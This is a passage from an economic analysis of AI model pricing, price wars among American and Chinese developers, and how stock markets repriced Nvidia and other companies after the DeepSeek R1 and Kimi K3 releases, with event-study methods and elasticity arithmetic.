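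|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 / $6 | $640 | 52 |

If K3 had used as many tokens as Sol, it would have cost between $1,720 and $2,070. Its actual cost implies that it used roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times as many. On the average task, K3 was only about 10% cheaper than Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. K3 was also the slowest model in the table. The cheap alternatives to Sol were Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, which scored lower than K3 but cost less than a third as much to run.

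*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why token use varies so much. Reasoning can partly substitute for a larger model. A small model can reach the right answer by writing a long chain of steps where a big one may need only a few, so the small model uses more tokens, though each is cheaper.

A model with a higher token price can therefore cost less per task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports costs from Anthropic's tests on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project would accept a model's code changes. Claude Opus 5.5 has half the token price of Claude Fable 5.2, but at its maximum effort setting it cost $12.82 per task. Fable, at a lower setting, earned nearly the same score for $6.72. At its own maximum, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored worse than it did one setting lower. Because a model's cost per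 task depends on how long the user lets it work, a single figure can make either model in a comparison look cheaper.

Failed attempts also add to the cost, and token prices don't include this. If each attempt costs $1 and half succeed, each success costs $2 on average, plus the cost of detecting the failures.

### The American government's cost tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has twice compared the cost of DeepSeek's models with that of American ones. For an evaluation published in September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Across 13 benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as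 GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's leading model at the time.

CAISI headed this result with the claim that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, and the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance. The agency had an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible. By September 2025, eight months after R1 undercut o1 on price, OpenAI had released much cheaper models. The result shows only that OpenAI also sold a cheap model of about the same quality, not that DeepSeek was expensive compared with the best American models.

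CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. To choose the reference model, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a demanding test for DeepSeek because it excludes any saving that comes from comparing V4 Pro with an expensive rival.

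| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input (text the system has recently processed) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the kind of work. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input. An agent working through a long programming job sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of its input is cached, which gives V4 Pro an advantage. A user who asks one question about a long new document would probably pay less for GPT-5.4 mini.

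CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures exclude money spent on failures. It also left out two of its nine benchmarks, because its method could not yet handle how one was scored and a run of GPT-5.4 mini on the other had technical problems. With only seven benchmarks, the result suggests a modest DeepSeek advantage rather than a precise ranking. The two evaluations also compared different DeepSeek and American models, so they do not show that DeepSeek's costs fell relative to a fixed standard.

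### The long fall in prices and the Chinese price war of 2024

Du's March 2026 study measures how AI prices have changed over time. It uses the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, collected on a single day, along with 3,237 records on training from Epoch AI's database and 62 prices dating back to 2020 from company pages and industry reports. Input prices fell 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, in February 2025.

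He sorted the models into three price tiers and fitted a curve of steady exponential decline to each:

$$P(t) = P_0 e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

| Tier, by input price per million tokens | Half-life of price | Share of variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid, $0.50–$5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

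The contrast between cheap models that keep getting cheaper and flagships whose prices stay steady is believable, but Du's method exaggerates it. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship tier, so the tier's prices cannot fall very far. He also sorts models inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using it as the starting point for the mid tier's price decline.

Du then used a standard test for a break in a series to find the date when the trend changed most sharply, which was 1 May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek released V2, the predecessor of V3, at $0.14, about a thirty-sixth as much. Within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices, some by more than 90%, in what became known as the Chinese price war. In July OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini at $0.15, one cent more than V2. Du concludes that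 technology drove prices down until May 2024 and that competition then drove them down faster.

The Chinese price cuts are good evidence of a rival's effect on prices. Several companies cut prices by similar amounts at almost the same time, and their costs are unlikely to have all dropped that month. They also sold broadly similar models to the same domestic customers, and theory predicts the most pass-through under those conditions.

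Du's case that the same thing happened worldwide is weaker. OpenAI must have planned GPT-4o well before V2 came out. His test tried many break dates and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes a break look more certain than it is, and only 16 of the 60 prices come from before the chosen date. His own figures also show that prices on OpenAI's main model line fell faster before the supposed start of competition than after it. The input price fell from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024, or about 4.6-fold a year, and then to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, or about 2.7-fold a year.

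Du's evidence that R1 eroded OpenAI's premium on reasoning models has a similar problem. For each quarter, he divides the price of reasoning models by that of other models, and the ratio drops from 18.8 in late 2024 to 0.51 in early 2025. But the early 2025 ratio uses R1's own price, so the drop reflects a cheap model entering the market rather than an expensive one becoming cheaper. The next quarter's ratio uses the price of OpenAI's o3 and goes back up to 23.4.

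Du also breaks the fall in costs down by source. Nearly all of it is a residual that his measured inputs, such as hardware, do not explain. He attributes this residual to better software and model design, which is probably right for much of it. But it could also include thinner profit margins, so the breakdown cannot separate cheaper production from tougher competition. He claims that every major open-source release triggers measurable price cuts by closed rivals, but he reports no test of this.

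If open models lowered the prices of closed ones, the price gap between them might be expected to narrow. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, finds that a typical closed model costs 5.6 times as much as a typical open one, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. However, the estimate of the trend is imprecise, and is consistent with the gap shrinking by about a quarter or nearly doubling each year.

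### Price cuts after R1 and K3

Individual price cuts show why prices fall better than averages do, because each cut has a date, a stated reason and a particular set of rivals.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI o3 | $10 / $40 to $2 / $8 |
| 30 July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 to $2 / $12 |
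| By 4 September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 to $4 / $20 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic's Fable line, 5.1 to 5.2 | $10 / $50 to $8 / $40 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's Astra line, GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 | $10 / $50 to $8 / $40 |

Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released the smaller reasoning model o3-mini at $1.10 and $4.40, its first new price since R1. OpenAI could not have built the model in that time, but it could have set the price, so R1 may have affected what it charged. OpenAI did not rush to match DeepSeek's prices on its most expensive models. In February it released GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model, at $75 and $150, and in the spring it charged $10 and $40 for o3, the successor to o1.

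OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% almost five months after R1's release. Two explanations for the cut don't mention DeepSeek. Willison (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee credited engineering work on the software that runs the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* links the cut to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been much cheaper than o3 at similar performance.

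The cut took OpenAI's price below the usual trend. The price of a given level of quality had been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, the $60 that OpenAI charged for o1-preview's output in September 2024 would have fallen to about $16 by June 2025, but OpenAI charged $8 for o3, a better model. The usual fall in costs probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and competition from Google and DeepSeek is the most likely other cause. The comparison is rough, though, because the trend already includes the effects of earlier competition.

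Competition was more visible in July 2026. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) describes a full-scale price war that month, with Chinese models such as K3 "bearing down on the U.S. market". Elon Musk's company released Grok 4.5 at a low price, Meta priced its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 aggressively, and Google introduced three Gemini "flash" models built for efficiency. Google competed on price mostly by releasing cheap new models, such as these and Gemini 2.0 Flash the year before.

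OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model, by 80% three weeks after launch. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) credits efficiency gains, including one that reduced the cost of serving the model by 20% and another that raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. Together these two would lower costs by about 30%, far short of 80%. Other improvements, for which OpenAI gives no figures, may make up some of the difference, but OpenAI probably also accepted a thinner margin. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said around that time that heavy use of OpenAI's models meant it did not need to be a very high-margin business.

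OpenAI also says that Luna does the work of the best models of a year earlier for about 6% of the cost per task. At Luna's launch price, the figure would have been about 30%, while the sixfold yearly fall in prices would put it at 17%. The July cut therefore moved Luna from above the trend to well below it, a bigger drop than three weeks of ordinary progress would explain.

K3 probably did not directly cause OpenAI's cut to Luna's price. At $15 per million output tokens, K3 cost more than Luna had even before the cut, and its natural rival was Sol, whose price OpenAI left unchanged that day. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) refers more broadly to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's new version of V4 Flash, at about 28 cents per million output tokens, was a much closer competitor to Luna. It came out the day after the cut, but an earlier version had been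 on sale since April.

Sol got cheaper within five weeks. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its price on 4 September as $4 and $20, closer to K3's $3 and $15. By then OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-6 Astra, and companies often discount a model once they have a better one to sell. K3 may have contributed to the price cut, but the timing fits OpenAI's own release just as well.

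Anthropic held out longest in the price war. At the start of August, when Axios called it the clearest holdout, Anthropic charged $25 for an amount of Opus 4.8 output that cost 28 cents on V4 Flash. Its first concession came with Claude Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the model kept Fable 5's main prices of $10 and $50 but that Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75%. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1*, this made typical work about 25% cheaper and work by agents up to 45% cheaper.

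Anthropic lowered the headline price in November while competing with an American rival, OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, notes that Fable 5.2 undercut GPT-6 Astra by 20%, at a time when Anthropic's growth had slowed and OpenAI's programming tool was winning users with lower prices. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at lower prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists them at $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2's. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the two companies have different models and different costs. It is the clearest case of price-matching among the leading models in 2025 and 2026, and no Chinese company was directly involved.

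### Prices in late 2026

Despite these cuts, customers who wanted the best model paid more per token at the end of 2026 than in early spring. *OpenAI Doubles the Price, Cuts Own Costs 35x* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, cost $5 for input and $30 for output, twice as much as GPT-5.4. It also argues that newer Nvidia hardware had made the model much cheaper for OpenAI to run, but OpenAI does not publish its running costs, so the size of that saving is a guess. OpenAI kept the same prices for GPT-5.6 Sol (Willison, 2026). It then charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's top output price rose from $15 to $50 in about six months, and the November cut lowered it only to $40.

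Anthropic's prices rose in a similar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus when it came out in June. Anthropic instead compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that had cost more than twice as much as Fable 5. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both cost less than the $60 that OpenAI had charged for o1's output before R1, and far less than the $150 it charged for GPT-4.5's. Per-token prices also don't reflect that the newer models can finish jobs no earlier model could.

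| Model | Date of price | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | $4 / $20 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $3 / $15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | $1.74 / $3.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

A company's nationality is a poor guide to its prices in this table. K3's prices are close to those of Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's Luna costs about a third as much per output token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chinese companies still have some of the lowest prices, such as V4 Flash's 28 cents. Competition has been strongest among the cheapest models, where several can do the same routine work. At the top of the market, only two or three companies sell models of similar ability, and they have changed their prices mainly in response to each other.

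## How stock markets repriced AI companies

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on the profits investors expect. They value a profit ten years away less than the same profit next year, because it is less certain and because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. Economists call the yearly rate of this markdown the discount rate. In the simplest version of the calculation, a company earns a profit of $E$ next year, the profit grows at a rate $g$ for ever, and investors use a discount rate $r$. The company is then worth

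$$V = \frac{E}{r-g}$$

Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion before 27 January 2025, when it lost 17% in a day. If the discount rate and expected growth rate stayed the same, investors must have cut the profits they expected by 17% in every future year. A much smaller cut in expected growth could also explain the fall. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 7%, a company is worth 33 times next year's profit. Lowering growth to 6.4% reduces that to 28 times, which is also a fall of about 17%. Slightly lower expectations for the 2030s can therefore remove more than half a trillion dollars from the value of a company this size, even if nobody expects its sales to drop next year.

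Investors may also have come to think it more likely that cheap models would halve Nvidia's profits, in which case a 17% fall means that they raised the probability by 34 percentage points. Or they may have decided that Nvidia was riskier than they had thought, which raises $r$. The share price alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

R1 raised doubts about how many chips Nvidia's customers would keep buying. In Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble on China’s DeepSeek AI Advances*, the analyst Javier Correonero explains that the case for investing in the AI supply chain had been that more spending led to better models. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on that basis. R1 seemed to show that a developer could get a comparable model with far fewer chips, so these companies might order fewer. They might instead order more if cheaper AI attracted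 enough extra use. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, and the fall in Nvidia's share price shows only that investors were more worried about lower orders that day.

The same news had different implications for other companies. Those that sell access to models might have to cut their prices, while those that use AI in their own products would pay less for it.

### The sell-off of 27 January 2025

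The safest way to measure a price move is from one day's close to another's, since reports written during trading often quote prices that do not last. Morningstar's index of American utilities, for example, was down 4.8% on the morning of 27 January and 3.6% at the close.

Nvidia closed 17% lower. The Edge Singapore, using Bloomberg data, puts the loss in market value at $589 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. Nvidia had also set the previous record, losing $279 billion the September before. A Reuters report by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, gives $593 billion, probably because it used a slightly different share count.

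Nvidia made up roughly 6.5% of the S&P 500, so its fall alone accounted for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's 1.5% loss. The other companies together lost little. The Nasdaq, which has a larger share of technology companies, fell 3.1%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*.

Shares in Nvidia's competitors and suppliers also fell. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports prices from mid-afternoon, when the chip designer Broadcom was down more than 19%. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, was down more than 15%, and ASML, which supplies TSMC with machines, was down nearly 8%. Oracle, a main investor in the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project announced days before, was down about 15%.

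Shares in some electricity companies fell even further than Nvidia's. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports closing losses of more than 28% for Vistra, 21.5% for GE Vernova and 20.8% for Constellation Energy. Vistra and Constellation had been among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of power. If AI needed fewer chips, data centres would use less electricity. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power rose the same day. Regulators set much of what these utilities may charge, so their shares had probably gained less from expectations of scarce, expensive power and had less to lose.

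Several technology companies also rose, including Apple (3.3%) and Meta (1.9%), while Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. Apple had fallen behind in AI and had spent comparatively little on it. Meta uses AI mostly inside its own apps, so cheaper methods could save it money. Shares in large "value" companies, those with low prices relative to their profits or assets, gained 1.69%. Investors had sharply changed their opinion of one group of companies and moved some of their money to others.

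### Why the fall came a week late

DeepSeek published R1's price and weights on 20 January, and had published V3's training cost in December. If share prices reflected all public information immediately, Nvidia's should have fallen on 21 January, the first trading day after the release.

The information was public, but few investors had taken it in. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that machine-learning specialists paid attention to R1 at once, while wider public interest peaked a week later. In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Yue Zhao (2025) tracks American Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on the release date, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in the American App Store on Sunday 26 January. Fortune (2025) reported that people were talking that weekend about how cheap the model was and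 its use of less advanced chips. American exchanges were closed, so all of this reached share prices at once on Monday.

Other news that week had pushed some AI shares up, including Microsoft's, which rose on plans for new AI infrastructure. An investor who understood R1 on 21 January also had little reason to sell Nvidia shares until others were likely to sell too. The App Store ranking may have mattered so much because it was simple and everyone knew that others had seen it.

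The delay makes it harder to choose the event window, the trading days over which a researcher measures the reaction. A window that starts on 24 January misses any selling by better-informed investors earlier that week, while one that starts on 21 January includes several days of unrelated news.

### Nvidia's recovery

The rebound began the next day. Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025) reports that Nvidia rose nearly 6% in Frankfurt on Tuesday. It closed almost 9% higher in New York. A share that has lost 17% must gain about 20% to recover, so Tuesday's rise made up a little over two-fifths of the loss. Nvidia did not close above its 24 January price again until June 2025. By then the whole market had fallen on fears about American tariffs and recovered, so the delay is a poor measure of how long investors worried about DeepSeek.

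Many analysts thought from the start that the market had overreacted, as Confino reported on 28 January 2025 in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*. Brian Colello, Morningstar's Nvidia analyst, kept his valuation of the company at $130 a share and argued that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so customers would keep buying all they could get. American technology shares soon resumed their rise after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions, according to InternetUA's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

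Chip demand kept growing, but I don't think this shows that the sellers were wrong. A share price averages over many possible futures, and only one of them happens. In January 2025, an investor could reasonably have thought there was a one-in-three chance that chip orders would collapse. The later boom is evidence that the fear was exaggerated, but it is only one outcome.

### Separating R1 from everything else

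Raw price changes mix the news under study with everything else that moved the market. Economists deal with this through an event study. They first estimate, from earlier data, how a share usually moves with the market, and then compute the part of its return that this does not explain, called the abnormal return:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

$R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s share on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the market's return. $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and $\alpha_i$ is its usual daily drift, which is tiny. If a share has a $\beta$ of 1.5 and the market loses 1.5% in a day, the share's expected return is about −2.25%. If it falls 17% instead, its abnormal return is about −14.75%. The estimated effect of the news is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window.

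Yue Zhao's event study of R1 covers the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. This is much smaller than Nvidia's loss because the group includes every listed company in the computer and electronic-equipment industries, as well as seven large companies, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple. The window also includes Nvidia's rebound on the 28th. Within the group, companies that had talked more about generative AI before the release fell further. Another event study, *Silicon Disruption* (2025), also finds that American semiconductor shares fell significantly, and that specialised companies were affected more than larger ones.

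Zhao's paper is mainly about companies that use AI. Zhao counted how often each company's managers mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 and split the sample at the median. The companies that mentioned it more gained 1.2% relative to the rest, and they kept this gain over the following month. The gain was larger for companies short of cash and for those with more secrets to protect, such as companies that spend heavily on research. This fits the idea that investors valued a cheap model that companies could run on their own computers. Zhao found no significant effect when repeating the test with mentions of tariffs instead of AI, or on the days before the release.

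Zhao estimates the gain to AI's users at $200.4 billion across 733 companies. That is about a third of Nvidia's loss, though Zhao calls the two comparable. At least by this estimate, investors expected AI's users to gain less than its suppliers would lose.

Adjusted returns have problems too. R1 was a large part of the reason the market fell on 27 January, so subtracting the market's move also subtracts some of R1's effect. Zhao's version of the formula further adjusts for differences between small and large companies and between value companies and expensive ones. Value shares rose that day and expensive ones fell, largely because of DeepSeek, so this adjustment probably removes some of R1's effect as well. There is also only one event, and a hundred chip companies that fall on the same day for the same reason are much closer to one observation than to a hundred.

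### Taboga's comparison of R1 and K3

No study of adjusted returns covers both releases. The best comparison is Taboga's, which uses raw returns. For each release, he chose a window based on market commentary and measured the percentage change from the first day's closing price to the last day's, which excludes trading on the first day.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
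| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost exactly the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but different companies were responsible. Nvidia accounted for most of the S&P 500's fall in January 2025. If its weight in the index was similar in July 2026, its 4.6% loss accounts for only about 0.3 of the 1.5 percentage points the index lost.

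Taboga's explanation is that R1 gave investors new information about production costs, while K3 only added another credible seller at about the going price. If a leading model cost a small fraction of what analysts had assumed, their forecasts of chip sales were too high, and chipmakers were worth less. Another seller mainly hurts companies that sell something similar.

Zhipu and MiniMax were in this position. K3 replaced Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open-weight model. It also accepted images, and MiniMax's had been the only leading open model to do so. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses. None of their shares fell more than 1.3%, and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%.

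OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so Taboga uses futures on their eventual share prices, which cryptocurrency exchanges offer. The futures fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic. Few people trade these contracts, so the drops are weak evidence of what investors in general believed.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Taboga says his figures describe what happened and do not estimate what the releases caused. I find the part about Zhipu and MiniMax convincing and the part about chips less so.

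The R1 window covers one trading session, since 25 and 26 January were a weekend, while the K3 window covers two. The choice of days also strongly affects the most striking number in the table, Taboga's 35.1% fall for Zhipu. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu fell 28.49% and MiniMax 15.62% on Friday 17 July alone, so Taboga's figure includes a loss of about 9% on Thursday, the day of the release. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), published on the Monday, reports that Zhipu fell almost 40% over two sessions, apparently Friday and Monday. All three figures can be right because they cover different days. By any of them, Zhipu fell many times more than Alibaba and Tencent, and no unrelated news from that week would explain its fall nearly as well as K3 does.

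A bigger problem with comparing the two episodes is that Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet publicly traded in January 2025. R1 would probably have hurt their shares too, because it was an open model that was better and cheaper than theirs, but nobody can know. The two episodes therefore differ partly because investors could sell shares in different companies.

Comparing the companies that appear in both columns is a fairer test, and the results mostly support Taboga. As a crude correction, we can subtract the Nasdaq 100's return from each company's. In January 2025, Nvidia was 14 points below the index and Meta was almost 5 points above it. In July 2026, Nvidia was only 1.5 points below, Meta 2.1 below and Alphabet 3.4 below. So relative to the index, companies that develop models did worse the second time, and the biggest chipmaker did far better. Microsoft is an exception, since it beat the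 index by more in 2026 than in 2025, but it depends largely on OpenAI's models and sells computing to other developers.

The chip shares are harder to interpret because they were already falling. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by InternetUA, reported that the chip index lost about 10% over the week that ended on 17 July. If that is the same index Taboga used, it must have lost 4% or 5% before his window opened, when K3 was not yet out. Fighting between the United States and Iran had also flared up again, and companies were reporting quarterly results. Taboga points out that such events could have hidden some of K3's effect as easily as they inflated it, so the effect could have been larger than the falls in his table.

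Many investors also treated K3 as news about chips, whatever its price per task. *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) reports that the South Korean and Taiwanese markets, where chipmakers make up a large share, closed more than 6% down on 17 July, and Japan's closed 4% down. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial said that investors in Tokyo and Taipei were "pricing in doubt about whether AI capex will ever pay off". ("Capex", or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres.) Investors had the same worry in January 2025, because they feared that developers would need fewer chips. In 2026 they could also fear that developers would never earn enough to pay for the chips if a rival kept giving away a model nearly as good.

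Other investors thought hardware companies would benefit. Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp., China's largest chipmaker, rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai on Monday, as investors expected competition between model developers to increase spending on infrastructure. Some fund managers also expected memory chipmakers to do well, because a model with 2.8 trillion weights needs so much memory. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, called the selling of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares "misplaced" because he doubted that American businesses would adopt Chinese models to save money.

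Alphabet's fall may have had little to do with K3. About 4 of its 6.5 points came on Thursday, before the sell-off in Asia, and it is unclear whether investors were reacting to K3, which had come out that day.

Percentages also obscure where the most money was lost. American technology companies lost far more dollars than the Chinese laboratories in both episodes. TechWeb put Zhipu's market value at HK$515.4 billion after Friday's fall, so Taboga's figure of 35.1% implies a loss of about HK$280 billion ($36 billion) over the period he measured. MiniMax lost about $2 billion. Nvidia's 4.6% fall comes to about $160 billion even if the company was worth no more than in January 2025. Percentages are still the right measure for Taboga's point, which is about how exposed companies were relative to their size.

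### How much did K3 wipe out?

Published dollar figures for the Kimi K3 sell-off differ by a factor of ten, largely because they measure different things.

- **$314 billion** is the estimate of Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG. It covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed, so it is a change in estimated valuations and not a loss on any stock exchange.
- **$470 billion**, or 3.2 trillion yuan, comes from 快科技's *Kimi K3发布让华尔街蒸发3.2万亿元！硅谷惊叹中国AI崛起速度* (2026), a Chinese technology site. It is a total for AI shares on the American market, but the site does not say which companies or days it covers.
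- **$3.3 trillion** appears in a TechTimes headline that Taboga cites, as a loss for chip stocks.

The $3.3 trillion figure cannot be the effect of K3. The SOX fell 5.8% in Taboga's window, and a fall of that size would erase $3.3 trillion only if the world's chip companies were worth about $57 trillion. Even with the 10% loss over the whole week, they would have to be worth $33 trillion. The headline figure must either include a much longer slide in chip shares or be a mistake.

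The totals for R1 are more consistent, since most reports count only Nvidia. S&P Global's *AI Brief* (2025) gives a broader figure, putting the fall in global share prices at about 1.4%, or $1.7 trillion. Taboga's world index fell 0.9% over the period he studied. These totals are not sensible measures of the damage done by a model, because share prices recovered much of the loss within days and some of the money had moved to other shares.

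### What usually happens when a model comes out

R1 and K3 are famous because share prices fell. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines how share prices respond to model releases more generally. It covers 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers, using a sample of American shares from March 2024 to March 2026.

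The researchers built a weekly index of growth in AI use from OpenRouter's records of tokens, spending and active users. They estimated each company's exposure to AI from how strongly its share price had moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the market as a whole. This measure does not depend on what the company makes. They compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

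High-exposure companies beat low-exposure ones by 1.7% from the day one of the five leading developers released a model to five trading days later. Adjusting for the market and other common patterns in share returns reduces this to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level, meaning a gap that large would appear by chance up to one time in ten if releases had no effect. The response to other developers' releases was weaker. High-exposure companies also did better by about 0.34% a week in weeks without a major release, so some of the 1.7% would have happened anyway. Part of the gain came before the release date, perhaps because news of a coming model often leaks.

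So a new model from a leading developer is usually mildly good news for companies whose shares follow AI use. R1 looks like an exception, but it is hard to compare with the study's results. The chip companies AMD and ON Semiconductor have some of the most negative exposures in the study, while retailers have the most positive of any industry and technology companies as a whole are close to zero. A release could therefore cut Nvidia's share price by 17% without much changing the gap the study measures. The study also pools DeepSeek's releases with those of four American companies, so it cannot show whether investors treat Chinese models differently, and the period it covers ends four months before K3's release.

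## What buyers did when prices fell

Investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they feared that more efficient AI models would reduce demand for its chips. Instead, people used far more AI, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled within a year. It is unclear how much of this growth came from cheap models. Many customers kept paying several times the price of the cheapest models for American ones, even where an open-weight model scored higher on benchmarks.

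### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers react to a price change. It is the percentage change in the amount they buy divided by the percentage change in the price, usually without the minus sign. If a 10% price cut leads customers to use 7% more tokens, the elasticity is 0.7. Those customers spend about 96% of what they did before, because they buy 107% as many tokens at 90% of the price.

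For larger price changes, economists often assume that the elasticity, $\varepsilon$, is the same at every price. The quantity $Q$ that buyers want at price $P$, and the amount they spend, are then

$$Q = kP^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad PQ = kP^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $k$ is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Total spending rises after a price cut if $\varepsilon$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Take customers who use 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and suppose the price halves:

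| Elasticity | Tokens after the cut | Spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | $500 |
| 0.7 | 162 million | $812 |
| 1 | 200 million | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | 283 million | $1,414 |

The same arithmetic applies to chips. If a new method halved the computing needed per token, and the price halved as a result, sellers would need half as many chips to serve the same usage. With an elasticity of 0.7, they would need 81% as many chips as before, because extra use would cancel more than three-fifths of the saving. This is the rebound effect. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would need 41% more chips than before. This is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who made the argument about coal in 1865.

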